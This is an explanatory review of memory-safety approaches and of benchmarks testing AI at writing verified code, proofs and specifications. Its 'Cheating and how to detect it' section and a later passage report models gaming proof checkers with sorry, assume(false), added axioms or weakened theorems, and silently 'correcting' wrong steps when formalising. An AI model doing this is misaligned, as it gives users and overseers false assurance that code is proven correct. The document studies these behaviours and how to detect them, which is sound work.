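*rust-in-peace* (Sergei G, 2026) describes a broader search that used AI agents to look for vulnerabilities in popular Rust libraries and some larger projects. He confirmed 63 findings by triggering each one in the real code, and discarded or downgraded candidates he couldn't reproduce. By 6 August 2026 he had sent 71 reports, and maintainers had fixed or otherwise resolved 33. Two of the bugs were in Chromium's Rust image code, and three were in the software that Google Fonts and others use to lay out text. People most often propose rewriting parsers like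 these first.

Many of the findings were crashes or extreme slowdowns that an attacker could trigger with a suitable input. Others were ordinary logic errors. A few kinds could undermine memory safety, such as a number that loses its upper digits and is then used in an unsafe block. Sergei G doesn't give a count for each kind or say how much code the agents searched, so the 63 findings can't be turned into a rate or compared with C. They do show that a port to Rust can still have many bugs for attackers to find, and that AI has made the search easier.

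### Recompiling C with Fil-C

Filip Pizlo's Fil-C, a compiler for C and C++, offers memory safety without a rewrite. It gives every pointer a hidden record of the memory that pointer may access. The program checks this record at each access and halts if the access is not allowed. A garbage collector reclaims memory only when no pointer to it is left, so an old pointer can't reach new data stored in the same place. Compiled with Fil-C, the copy routine with no length check would halt at the twenty-first byte, as it would in Rust.

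Fil-C is attractive because the source code hardly changes, so undocumented behaviour survives and there is no translation step to introduce regressions like Bun's 19. Fil-C also has no equivalent of the unsafe block for a programmer to get wrong.

This makes programs slower and increases their memory use. Reports from 2025 put the slowdown between almost nothing and about four times. Fil-C's pointers don't work with ordinary compiled C, so users have to recompile every library a program depends on, including the standard C library. In 2025, Fil-C ran only on Linux with x86 processors. Code that uses pointers in unusual ways or includes assembly may need changes, and Fil-C mostly can't be used for operating-system kernels or small embedded devices.

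People who favour rewriting also reply that Rust's compiler catches many errors before the program runs. A use-after-free that it would reject stays in a Fil-C program until some input triggers it and the program crashes. Recompiling with Fil-C also brings none of the savings in review and rollbacks that Google found with Rust. Bun got 2–5% faster after its rewrite, according to its author's benchmarks.

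These advantages matter most for code that people still change often or that has to be fast. People don't change sudo often, and it runs so briefly that few users would notice even a fourfold slowdown. If sudo had been compiled with Fil-C instead, the 2021 overflow would have ended in a crash, and Ubuntu's users would not have been exposed to the two new flaws in sudo-rs.

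## Controlled tests of AI at writing verified code and proofs

Guarantees stronger than those of Rust or Fil-C need a specification and a proof, and Kleppmann's argument depends on AI making the proofs much cheaper. Researchers can test this directly by giving a model a specification, letting it write a program and a proof, and running a proof checker on the result. Since mid-2025 the best scores on some of these tests have risen from under 5% to almost 100%.

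### The propose-check-repair loop

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use the word "vericoding" for generating formally verified code from a formal specification. Their procedure is typical:

```
1. Give the model the specification, with gaps for code and proof.
2. The model fills the gaps.
3. Look for forbidden shortcuts, and run the checker.
4. If there are none and the checker accepts, stop: success.
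5. Otherwise send the model the error messages and go back to 2,
   up to a fixed number of tries.
```

Most tasks allowed five tries. The model itself doesn't change between tries, but its next prompt includes the errors from the last one.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give a small example, a function that reverses the digits of a number. The variable cur holds the digits still to be moved, and res holds the digits reversed so far. For 123 they change like this:

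```
at the start     cur = 123    res = 0
after 1 pass     cur = 12     res = 3
after 2 passes   cur = 1      res = 32
after 3 passes   cur = 0      res = 321
```

The proof needs a loop invariant. Claude Opus 5.5 chose the invariant that neither cur nor res is negative, and that moving the remaining digits of cur onto res would always give the same final answer, here 321. Each pass moves one digit, which preserves the invariant. When cur reaches 0, no digits remain to be moved, so res must be the answer. Claude took about two minutes and three submissions to turn this argument into roughly 150 lines of Lean, which also cover negative numbers and results too big for 32 bits.

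The repair step makes a large difference. In another test by Serbanuta and colleagues, Opus 5.5 wrote Verus proofs for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs in a benchmark, succeeding on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten attempts. In *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), repair nearly tripled Gemini 3 Flash's success rate in Dafny. But GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, soon stopped improving with repair, and it did at least as well when it used the same computing power for fresh attempts.

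Newer systems give the model more freedom than a fixed loop does. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system built mostly at Amazon. It lets an AI agent run Lean at any point and hand parts of the proof to copies of itself. A copy can spend dozens of steps on a lemma and return only the lemma, which keeps its failed attempts out of the main agent's context. The hardest proofs used more than 300 copies.

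Developers can also use the checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, the checker marks each one valid or invalid, and training makes attempts like the valid ones more likely. The model can learn this way without human-written proofs. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* describes AlphaProof, which trained this way on millions of mathematics problems that software had translated into formal language. For the hardest problems, it also generates millions of variants and trains on them before answering.

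The model in *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) received training of this general kind for proofs about code, and learned to break a theorem about a program into lemmas. *Eureka* (2026) reports that this model proved 68.8% of the tasks in VERINA, a Lean benchmark, whereas general-purpose models proved 10.6–19.6% with 128 attempts each. But agents that revised their work using Lean's feedback all proved or resolved at least 84.7%. One of these agents, EasyProver, used Claude Fable 5 with no extra training for the task. Having a strong general model revise its work using Lean's feedback can therefore replace specialised training, although the companies that make general models may already train them on proofs.

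### The main benchmarks and their scores

Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, library documentation and older verification benchmarks, removing any existing code and proofs: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. Their headline success rates of 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model reached 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Arithmetic on very large integers, which cryptography depends on, was much harder. The best single-model scores on those tasks were 25.8% in Dafny, 3.2% in Verus and 12.9% in Lean, even with ten tries.

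VERINA has 189 tasks in Lean. CLEVER (*Clever*, 2025) has 161 Lean tasks. In each, the model writes a specification from an English description, proves it equivalent to a reference specification, writes the program, and proves that the program meets the reference. NTP4VC has 600 verification conditions taken from existing verification projects. Verification conditions are the logical formulas that a verifier produces from annotated code. AlgoVeri has 77 textbook algorithms, such as sorting and finding shortest paths, with matching specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean.

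*VeriContest* (2026) provides about 1,000 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with specifications in Verus. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of them, but given the code and the specification, it proved that the code met the specification in one attempt for only 13.8%.

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that no benchmark for Lean or Verus has become standard, so the best way to track progress is to compare old and new scores on several of them.

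| Benchmark | Best score at first publication | Best score by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 4.9% | 100% resolved (EasyProver) |
| CLEVER, all four steps | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Sosso and colleagues) |
| NTP4VC | 3.0% | 99.5% resolved (EasyProver) |
| AlgoVeri, in Lean | 14.3%, with ten runs per task | 100% resolved (EasyProver) |
| VeriContest, proofs only | 13.8%, one attempt in Verus | 100%, with repair, in Lean (Serbanuta and colleagues) |

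The CLEVER result, from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), looks low mainly because about half of CLEVER's reference specifications are faulty.

"Resolved" means that the system either proved the statement or proved it false. A score of 100% resolved on VERINA therefore doesn't mean that the system proved 189 programs correct. Harmonic's Aristotle, an earlier system, proved 160 of the tasks and disproved another 23. On NTP4VC, EasyProver produced 588 proofs and 9 disproofs.

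Serbanuta and colleagues proved 1,325 theorems covering all 1,007 VeriContest problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20, and the whole run cost $1,792. The researchers work for Asymptotic, a company with a verifier to promote, but Lean's kernel checked every proof. Readers have to take more on trust with the translation of the specifications from Verus. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 translations. AI agents reviewed most of the others, but only a sample of 40 from one group of 178.

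Cheap models improved just as quickly. In a smaller test on ten of the theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none in 43 attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at medium effort, for about 50 cents each.

### Why success differs between languages

AlgoVeri gives the cleanest comparison between languages because its specifications mean the same thing in each one. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

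In Dafny, integers have no maximum size and a solver fills in most of the proof, so the model mainly has to get the reasoning right. Verus also uses a solver, but it verifies Rust, in which a 32-bit number can overflow and the ownership rules apply. Models often wrote Verus code that didn't parse. Bursuc and colleagues add that Verus is newer, so models have been trained on fewer examples of it. In Lean, the model has to find many of the proof steps itself, and weaker models used lemmas and tactics that don't exist. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean code in the models' training data came mostly from mathematics. They also point out that a person writing Lean sees the state of the proof continuously, whereas their models were shown it five times.

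The test imposed this last handicap, and agents that can run Lean freely don't have it. By October 2026 EasyProver had resolved all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. On VeriContest, Opus 5.5 solved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest proofs when working in Verus, and every problem in Lean. For programs of this size, the choice of language may now depend more on what people need from the proof, since anyone can recheck a Lean proof, but accepting a Verus result means trusting Verus and its solver.

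### From short functions to whole systems

Competition problems are short and self-contained, whereas *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) uses 849 functions and lemmas from eight real Rust systems, including an operating system and a memory allocator, that experts had verified with Verus. Tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in older Verus benchmarks. The model receives the code and specification and must write the proof. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 94% of tasks, at an average of 15 minutes and $13.65 per task. OpenAI's older o4-mini succeeded on 17% in a similar set-up.

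Results were better on real systems than on textbook algorithms partly because Opus 4.5 was a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash and worked as an agent. AlgoVeri's models had to write the program as well as the proof, while the tasks from real systems came with code that experts had written to be verified. Loops were also rare in these systems. Loop invariants made up less than 2% of the proof text in VeruSAGE-Bench, compared with 64% in one older benchmark. The difficulty in VeruSAGE-Bench was mostly in breaking a long argument into lemmas.

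Removing the experts' lemmas also reduced Opus 4.5's score from 92% to 87% on the 460 tasks that used them. For a controller of Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many machines, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at $96 each. The controller's specifications averaged over 2,000 lines.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing both code and proofs for whole repositories. The researchers translated 43 projects into Lean, with 2,705 specifications in all, and counted a repository as solved only if the agent proved every specification within 90 minutes. GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting proved 87% of the specifications and solved 27 repositories, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8.

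If each specification had an independent 87% chance of success, an agent would finish an average repository, which has about 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished more than half of the repositories, so its failures must cluster in certain ones. Ye and colleagues found that the remaining specifications typically depended on a few shared invariants that the agent had never discovered. Success also fell as proofs needed longer chains of lemmas, from 84% for specifications that needed no helper lemma to 51% for those with chains of four or more.

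Ganguly and colleagues made another hard test from short programs. They had AI write Rust solutions to programming problems, translated them into Lean, and had AI write specifications for them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. All the VeriContest proofs succeeded, although they too had to deal with overflow, array bounds and generated loops. The time limit is probably not the main reason for the difference, since nine in ten of the VeriContest proofs took less than nine minutes. For VeriContest, Serbanuta and colleagues used a newer model and expert-reviewed specifications. Some of the unproved specifications in Ganguly and colleagues' test may be false, although EasyProver disproved none of them.

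Vero contains no concurrent programs. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on concurrent code, such as locks and queues that several threads share. The researchers removed parts of existing Verus proofs and gave agents 20 minutes to restore them. Many of the gaps involved ghost code, which exists only for the proof and never runs. Such code might record which thread has permission to use a piece of memory.

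Agents using GPT-5.6 Luna filled 75–85% of the 75 single gaps, but repaired only 29–47% of the 17 modules with all the selected proofs removed. Luna is a small model, and even its successor, GPT-6 Luna, proved none of the ten VeriContest theorems at the same medium effort. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled five of the seven gaps that had defeated every Luna agent, but repaired only one of the seven remaining modules. Concurrency is clearly harder when many proofs have to fit together, but these results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

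### Leaked answers and faulty specifications

A benchmark's answers may have been in a model's training data. VeriContest's Verus proofs have been on GitHub since May 2026, before the release of Opus 5.5. Nobody had published Lean proofs of the same theorems, so Opus 5.5 could not have copied those, though it might have reused an invariant from the Verus proofs. VeruSAGE-Bench has a better control, because 157 of its tasks came from an operating system that was not yet public. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of those, almost the same as its overall score, so memorization probably explains little of its success. Ribeiro and colleagues blocked web searches and repeated any run in which an agent had found an outside solution.

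Faulty specifications are a more serious problem. Sosso and colleagues reported errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's developers agreed with every finding. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents proved that 12 of VERINA's specifications were impossible to meet. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and judged that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had been badly translated from another language.

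In Vero, an agent can report such errors formally by submitting a proof that a specification is impossible to meet or that several contradict each other. The benchmark's developers then correct the specifications. This catches specifications that demand too much, but not those that demand too little, because a weak specification can be met and is easy to prove.

Zhao and colleagues saw models exploit weak specifications by substituting simpler algorithms, for example by leaving out the step that makes a data structure called union-find fast. In Vero, Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent used a simpler, slower algorithm than the original and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when it used the original algorithms. These programs met their specifications, and where speed doesn't matter, having a proof makes them better than faster programs without one.

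### Cheating and how to detect it

Models also sometimes get a program accepted without proving it correct. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands for a missing proof, and a file that contains it still compiles, with a warning. In Verus, `assume(false)` adds a contradiction to the assumptions, so any claim passes. A model can also take the claim it was supposed to prove and add it as an axiom, or replace a postcondition with one that is always true. *Vero* also guards against a subtler trick, in which the proof is about one function but the computer runs another.

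Models sometimes cheat in these tests. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to complete in Vero, the grader rejected about 14% because the agent had cheated. In AlgoVeri, Dafny accepted 55.8% of Gemini's solutions, but the share fell to 40.3% after an AI judge removed solutions that cheated or used the wrong algorithm. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models can also silently weaken theorems in ordinary work, where there may be no grader to catch it.

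The simplest countermeasure is to stop the model from changing the theorem. The Vero grader starts with a fresh copy of the repository and adds only the parts that the agent is allowed to write. Serbanuta and colleagues require everything outside the proof to match the original byte for byte. They then use Lean to list the axioms the proof depends on, and accept only Lean's three standard ones. This also catches `sorry`, which Lean counts as an axiom.

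Stricter rules about axioms can lower an agent's score. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 solved 100 repository tasks under the benchmark's own rules. Excluding proofs with disallowed axioms left 96 at a high effort setting and 89 at a low one. Using a disallowed axiom is not always an attempt to cheat. For example, the common Lean tactic `native_decide` runs a compiled program to settle a calculation and adds an axiom that the result is right. The conclusion may well be true, but readers have to trust Lean's compiler as well as its small kernel.

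Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, checks a finished proof independently of the tools the agent used to write it. It is meant to confirm that the theorem is the one requested, that no proof is missing, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Ganguly and colleagues ignore an agent's own report of success and count a proof only if it passes comparator. Lean's public leaderboard also uses it to verify submissions, and Keles describes it as becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof.

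A bug in the kernel could still cause it to accept a false proof. Keles writes that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind, though he gives no example of an AI exploiting such a bug. Rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel reduces the risk, since both kernels would then have to accept a false proof. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT*, an independent checker accepted all 69 proofs in one such test. Verus leaves no comparable proof to recheck, so Ribeiro and colleagues use a program to look for forbidden changes to the code and specification, and otherwise rely on Verus.

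No recheck can tell whether the specification was worth proving, or catch misleading definitions like those in some of Sonny's trick files.

### What the scores can predict

A proof that passes these checks is valid, so a high score is good evidence that AI can do the same for similar code. Low scores are less informative because they may reflect a weak model or a short time limit, and they go out of date quickly. VERINA's best score rose from 4.9% to 100% resolved in about 17 months.

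Deployed software differs from benchmark code in ways that make it harder to verify. The benchmarks usually supply a specification, whereas the owner of an old program often has to get one written first. The benchmarks also favour code that is correct and suits the tools. Ganguly and colleagues excluded hash tables and programs that keep state between calls, both common in real software. Serbanuta and colleagues had to alter the code or specification of 27 problems, in two cases by replacing a hash table with a plain list.

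The costs are also hard to extrapolate. A proof cost about $1 for a competition problem, $14 for a function in a real system, and $96 for a function in the Kubernetes controller when the agent had to find the lemmas itself. These figures cover AI use but not the work of preparing the code and specification. They also cover only the first proof of a program. Ye and colleagues leave the task of updating proofs when code changes to future benchmarks. Serbanuta and colleagues, who verify code for paying customers, write that they don't yet know how much of their perfect score will carry over to that work.

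## Studies of AI at writing specifications

A proof checker can reject a bad proof from an AI system, but not a bad specification. In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025), Mike Dodds argues that most software has no specification to verify against. He imagines aliens who will destroy humanity unless it delivers a verified version of GCC within a year. He bets that people could do it for less than the cost of one run of Marvel films ($2.2–2.4 billion), because Leroy has already shown how to verify a compiler. If the aliens wanted a verified web browser instead, nobody could start, because nobody has precisely defined what a web browser is.

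Dodds thinks the most useful specifications are mathematically simple and describe a system with a clear boundary. Designers and users agree on them, and they change little when the system does. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels suit this kind of specification, and they are also the systems people have managed to verify. He doubts that anyone can write a precise and coherent specification for a word processor, or even for the PDF format. Whoever tried would have to decide what the software is for. Someone specifying a browser, for example, would have to decide whether it should refuse a badly written page or display as much of it as possible, which mathematics can't determine.

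### Where a specification can come from

AI can start from the many informal descriptions that developers leave behind. Published standards are the best starting point because engineers have already argued over the details. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes 3DGen, which uses AI agents to translate internet protocol standards into format descriptions, from which EverParse generates verified parsers. 3DGen has done this for 20 formats, including ones used by DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Lahiri works at Microsoft Research and helped build 3DGen.

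Old software often has no such document, so the code itself may be the only complete account of what it does. Suppose a shop gives a discount on orders of ten items or more, but its program checks for more than ten. A specification copied from the program will contain the same error, so the proof will succeed even though customers who order exactly ten items are charged too much.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models write specifications that don't match the requirements. The study used 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of them wrong. Three models received each program and its problem statement, without being told whether the program was right, and wrote specifications for Frama-C to check the program against. A wrong program should fail verification against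 a faithful specification. Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

Across the three models, Frama-C accepted a wrong program 185 times. In 111 cases the specification matched the program's mistaken behaviour, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the mistake. Most of the remaining failures were less dangerous, and more than half of them were invalid syntax. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning mode, which probably lowered the scores.

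Specifications copied from code are tempting because they are easier to prove. One contest problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that starts as a single cell and grows by a layer at each step. A correct program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the program, it copied the formula into the specification, and Frama-C immediately proved that the program matched it. This proof showed only that the program computes its own formula. When GPT-5.5 was also given the problem, it defined the diamond layer by layer, which is closer to what the problem asks. Frama-C could not prove that the program met this specification, because linking the layers to the formula requires a proof by induction.

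Tests are a safer source of specifications in one respect, because somebody has usually thought about the expected answers. But each test covers only one input, so somebody has to generalise from it. A fuzzing harness gives no expected answers, but it identifies an entry point and the inputs to feed it, so "No input makes this harness crash" is almost a finished specification. Anthropic used fuzz-test entry points this way for its October 2026 proofs.

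A slow reference program can also serve as the specification for a fast one, as de Moura recommends. For example, the reference for a fast search of a sorted list could check every position from left to right. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, did something similar when it proved that a C++ function is equivalent to a simpler model in Rocq. The reference can still be wrong, but people can read it more easily and run it on examples.

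Only users can answer some questions about what a program should do. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person might want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might want every repeated number removed, which leaves 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder looks for cases like this, where several AI-written programs disagree, and asks the user which answer is right. In a trial with 15 professional developers, the tool raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The trial was small and used short functions, but answering a few concrete questions is much easier than writing a formal specification.

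### Measuring soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it accepts only correct results, and complete if it accepts every correct result. A wrong program can pass an unsound specification, and a correct program can fail an incomplete one. Some researchers, including Lahiri, swap the two terms, so it is clearer to call a specification too weak if it accepts wrong results and too strong if it rejects correct ones.

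The most direct way to measure this is with cases where people already know the right verdict. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this method with a program that finds the position where a number first appears in a sorted list. Positions start at 0, and the answer is −1 if the number is missing. Each row of the table gives a specification with one mistake and a case that exposes it.

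| Mistake in the specification | Test case | Right verdict | Verdict given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids repeated numbers | The list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept | reject |
| Allows unsorted lists | The list 3, 2, 3 | reject | accept |
| Never allows the answer −1 | Find 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; answer −1 | accept | reject |
| Allows any position of the number | Find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; answer 3 | reject | accept |

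A specification's score is then the share of cases it classifies correctly. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models using one such score, the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. But a specification can pass every test and still be wrong about a case outside the tests.

Researchers can also test a specification by deliberately breaking a correct program, for example by changing "<" to "≤", and checking whether the verifier rejects it. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this to a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. An AI-written specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it allowed "a" to become "Q". It also excluded valid inputs such as "+". The verifier still accepted the correct method. An existing benchmark makes 33 altered versions of this method, but two of them behave like the original, so even a perfect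 specification can't score 100%. The score also doesn't show whether the precondition or the postcondition needs fixing. On another set of programs, *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) reports that a verifier using AI-written specifications rejected over three-quarters of the altered versions, counting only specifications that the correct program met.

If an expert has written a specification, a verifier can try to prove that it and the AI's specification imply each other. Such a proof covers every input, not just a sample. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the shortest list in a collection. The AI's specification required the result to have the right length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The expert's specification rules out that result, so the verifier can't prove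 that the AI's specification implies the expert's.

Failed proofs are harder to interpret than successful ones. The two specifications may really differ, or the prover may be too weak to show that they are equivalent. The expert may also be wrong.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues also checked the tests. They took AI-written specifications that matched the expert's, made one known change to each, and ran the changed versions on known good and bad cases.

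| Change to the specification | Number made | Caught by tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strong | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition too weak | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition too weak | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition too strong | 72 | 0 |

The zero is expected because the researchers kept only changes that the correct program still satisfied, so its outputs could not show that a postcondition was too strong. The weak postconditions matter more because they let wrong programs through, and the tests missed nearly one in five of them.

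The easiest check is to have an AI translate the specification back into plain language and compare the result with the original request. A person or another model can do the comparison, but either may overlook a missing word, and the translation may leave out the detail that is wrong. Writing the specification in several formal languages and comparing the versions can expose an ambiguous request, but *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) acknowledges that this can't show which reading the user meant.

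### How well models write specifications

In 2025, *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues) found that OpenAI's o3 wrote a sound and complete specification 52.3% of the time on short Lean tasks. It succeeded far less often at proofs, but AI models have since improved so much at proofs that they may now be better at them than at specifications.

Agarwal and colleagues ran the most informative test of 2026, using 581 problems from the programming contest website Codeforces. Contestants there try to break each other's programs with awkward inputs, which gave the researchers realistic invalid inputs and wrong answers. Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could run Verus and try its draft specification on three sample cases, but it could not see a much larger set.

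Specifications written by Gemini 3.1 Pro passed every hidden test on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored 21.5–25.5%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the researchers had checked only that specifications accept valid cases, so many of its specifications also accepted invalid ones.

GPT-5.3-Codex could often solve the problems it specified incorrectly. The researchers had it write ordinary Python programs for 187 of these problems, and 153 of the programs were correct. It also missed errors when judging its own work, approving 49 of the 191 faulty specifications that compiled.

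Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o, on 762 tasks in which the model wrote both the specification and the proof. Of about 7,000 results that Verus accepted, 23.6% failed at least one test case. Verus could prove only 46.8% equivalent to the reference specification. If the references were right, probably between 47% and 76% of the specifications were good.

The researchers used five warning signs to find 61 suspicious reference specifications, and reviewers judged 36 of these probably defective. One was for a program that finds the smallest number in an array, and it didn't require the answer to be in the array. All eleven AI-written specifications that Verus had accepted for this task included this requirement, and ten of them matched the reference once the researchers corrected it. The AI's specification for the shortest list had the same kind of omission, so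 people and models seem to leave out similar requirements.

Low scores can also come from the way researchers measure. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to write Rocq specifications for 164 short Python functions, then had an AI try to prove that each specification accepted the known right answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had 28% of its specifications pass. Only 30% of the experts' specifications passed, so the prover probably caused most of the failures.

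In their audit of CLEVER, Sosso and colleagues likewise found that agents using Claude Opus 4.6 judged that they had produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of the tasks, but could prove equivalence to the reference for only about 40%. Many references were faulty, and 13 tasks had another reasonable reading. When the researchers asked Claude to write out every reasonable reading of the tasks that hadn't yet matched, only 15 of its 290 attempts agreed with the reference.

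More troublingly, models correct mistakes in what they translate without flagging them. Cornish and colleagues' *FaithformBench* (2026) tests this with steps from mathematical arguments, some deliberately wrong. Among models trained specially to translate into formal language, those best at translating correct steps were also the most likely to correct wrong ones. In one example, which Tolmach and Klaus retell, the wrong step was "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3^x = 5. This made the assumptions contradictory, and because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, the false one became provable.

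*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that the translation misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean would not compile the step as written, so the system kept revising its translation until the error was gone.

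The repair loop that helps so much with proofs is therefore risky for specifications. When a proof fails, the model should change the proof, but when a specification fails, the error message doesn't show whether the specification or the program is wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues tried repeated repair on the incorrect programs in their study, with a second AI deciding when to stop. The overall share of faithful specifications rose from 25% to 29%, but GPT-5.5 did best after one round and then got worse.

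These studies used short, clearly stated problems, which are easier to specify than most deployed software. They didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

### Whether people notice a wrong specification

People may not reliably catch the errors in specifications that AI drafts. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. Each read short functions and judged whether AI-written assertions about their results were right. They recognised 74% of the right assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, about what they would have got by guessing. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 out of 5. Experience made no measurable difference.

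The hardest example was a function that returns the numbers two lists share, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion kept repeats from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it rejected the right answer, [1]. Of the people who saw the right assertion, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the wrong one noticed the mistake.

Plain English explanations didn't help overall, even when they were exact. Explanations that left something out led to worse judgements than exact ones, and made people more confident than no explanation did. This is evidence against translating specifications back into plain language, at least if a person reads the translation once and gives a verdict.

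Every wrong assertion in the experiment rejected some right answer. A proof attempt would often expose that kind of mistake, since a correct program can't satisfy the assertion, so the result is less worrying for verification than it looks. Assertions that are too weak are more dangerous, and there is less evidence about them. The programmers rated how fully each assertion described its function, and for the correct assertions these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with an independent measure of how many bugs each assertion would catch.

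Experts also miss weak specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two arrays share, and expert reviewers had labelled it strong. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbade repeats, but an empty result always satisfies it, even if the arrays are identical. An automated check that substituted wrong outputs found the weakness the reviewers had missed.

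There is also little reason to think that people would do better without AI. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that students using Alloy, a language for describing systems, produced an average of 137 different incorrect formalisations per requirement, and 312 for the requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues". *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports that both learners and researchers misread formulas in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time.

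### Runtime Verification's argument, and properties that need little judgement

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus respond to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Cherny had asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise one of the company's software kits, and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but deny that such a run proves the code correct. If an AI writes the model of the program, the specification and the proof, a mistake in the model or the specification can make the proof irrelevant.

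Their example is a queue that several threads share. Before anyone can prove anything about it, somebody has to decide whether the theorem should say that the queue is memory-safe, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled thread can't hold up all the others. The theorem also depends on whether they assume the machine can run out of memory.

The model of the program can be wrong even when the property is clear. *SysMoBench* (2025) tests whether AI can describe real systems in TLA+, a language that Amazon and Microsoft use to check designs. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the benchmark's developers asked Claude to describe etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data on several machines. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but reflected little of etcd's code. Leading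 AI models scored nearly 100% on the benchmark for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code.

Runtime Verification sells the expert modelling that it calls the new bottleneck, so it has a reason to emphasise the difficulty. But most of its evidence comes from academic benchmarks, and Agarwal and colleagues' results support its claim about specifications. Its claim about models applies mainly when an AI rewrites the program by hand in another language. Tolmach and Klaus themselves recommend translating the program mechanically instead, and proofs about binaries avoid the problem because one processor model works for every program.

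The difficulty of writing a specification also depends heavily on the property. Dodds points to Rust's guarantee against memory errors as a simple specification that covers every safe program. We can require that a browser never write outside its memory without specifying what the browser is for. "This library never crashes on any input up to a given size" is nearly as reusable. So is the requirement that decompressing a compressed file return the original, although a program that doesn't compress anything also satisfies it.

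A short property can also be specific to one system. Monad accepts transactions before it works out their effects, so it may rely on account balances that are a few blocks out of date. Category Labs wanted to guarantee that every accepted transaction can still pay its fee when it runs. The guarantee takes one sentence to state, and a failure could halt the whole blockchain. In July 2025 the team spent four person-weeks proving it by hand for a model of the design. In the process, they found a mistake in the design document before anyone had written the code. The design protected only the sender's balance, but one person's transaction could sometimes empty another person's account.

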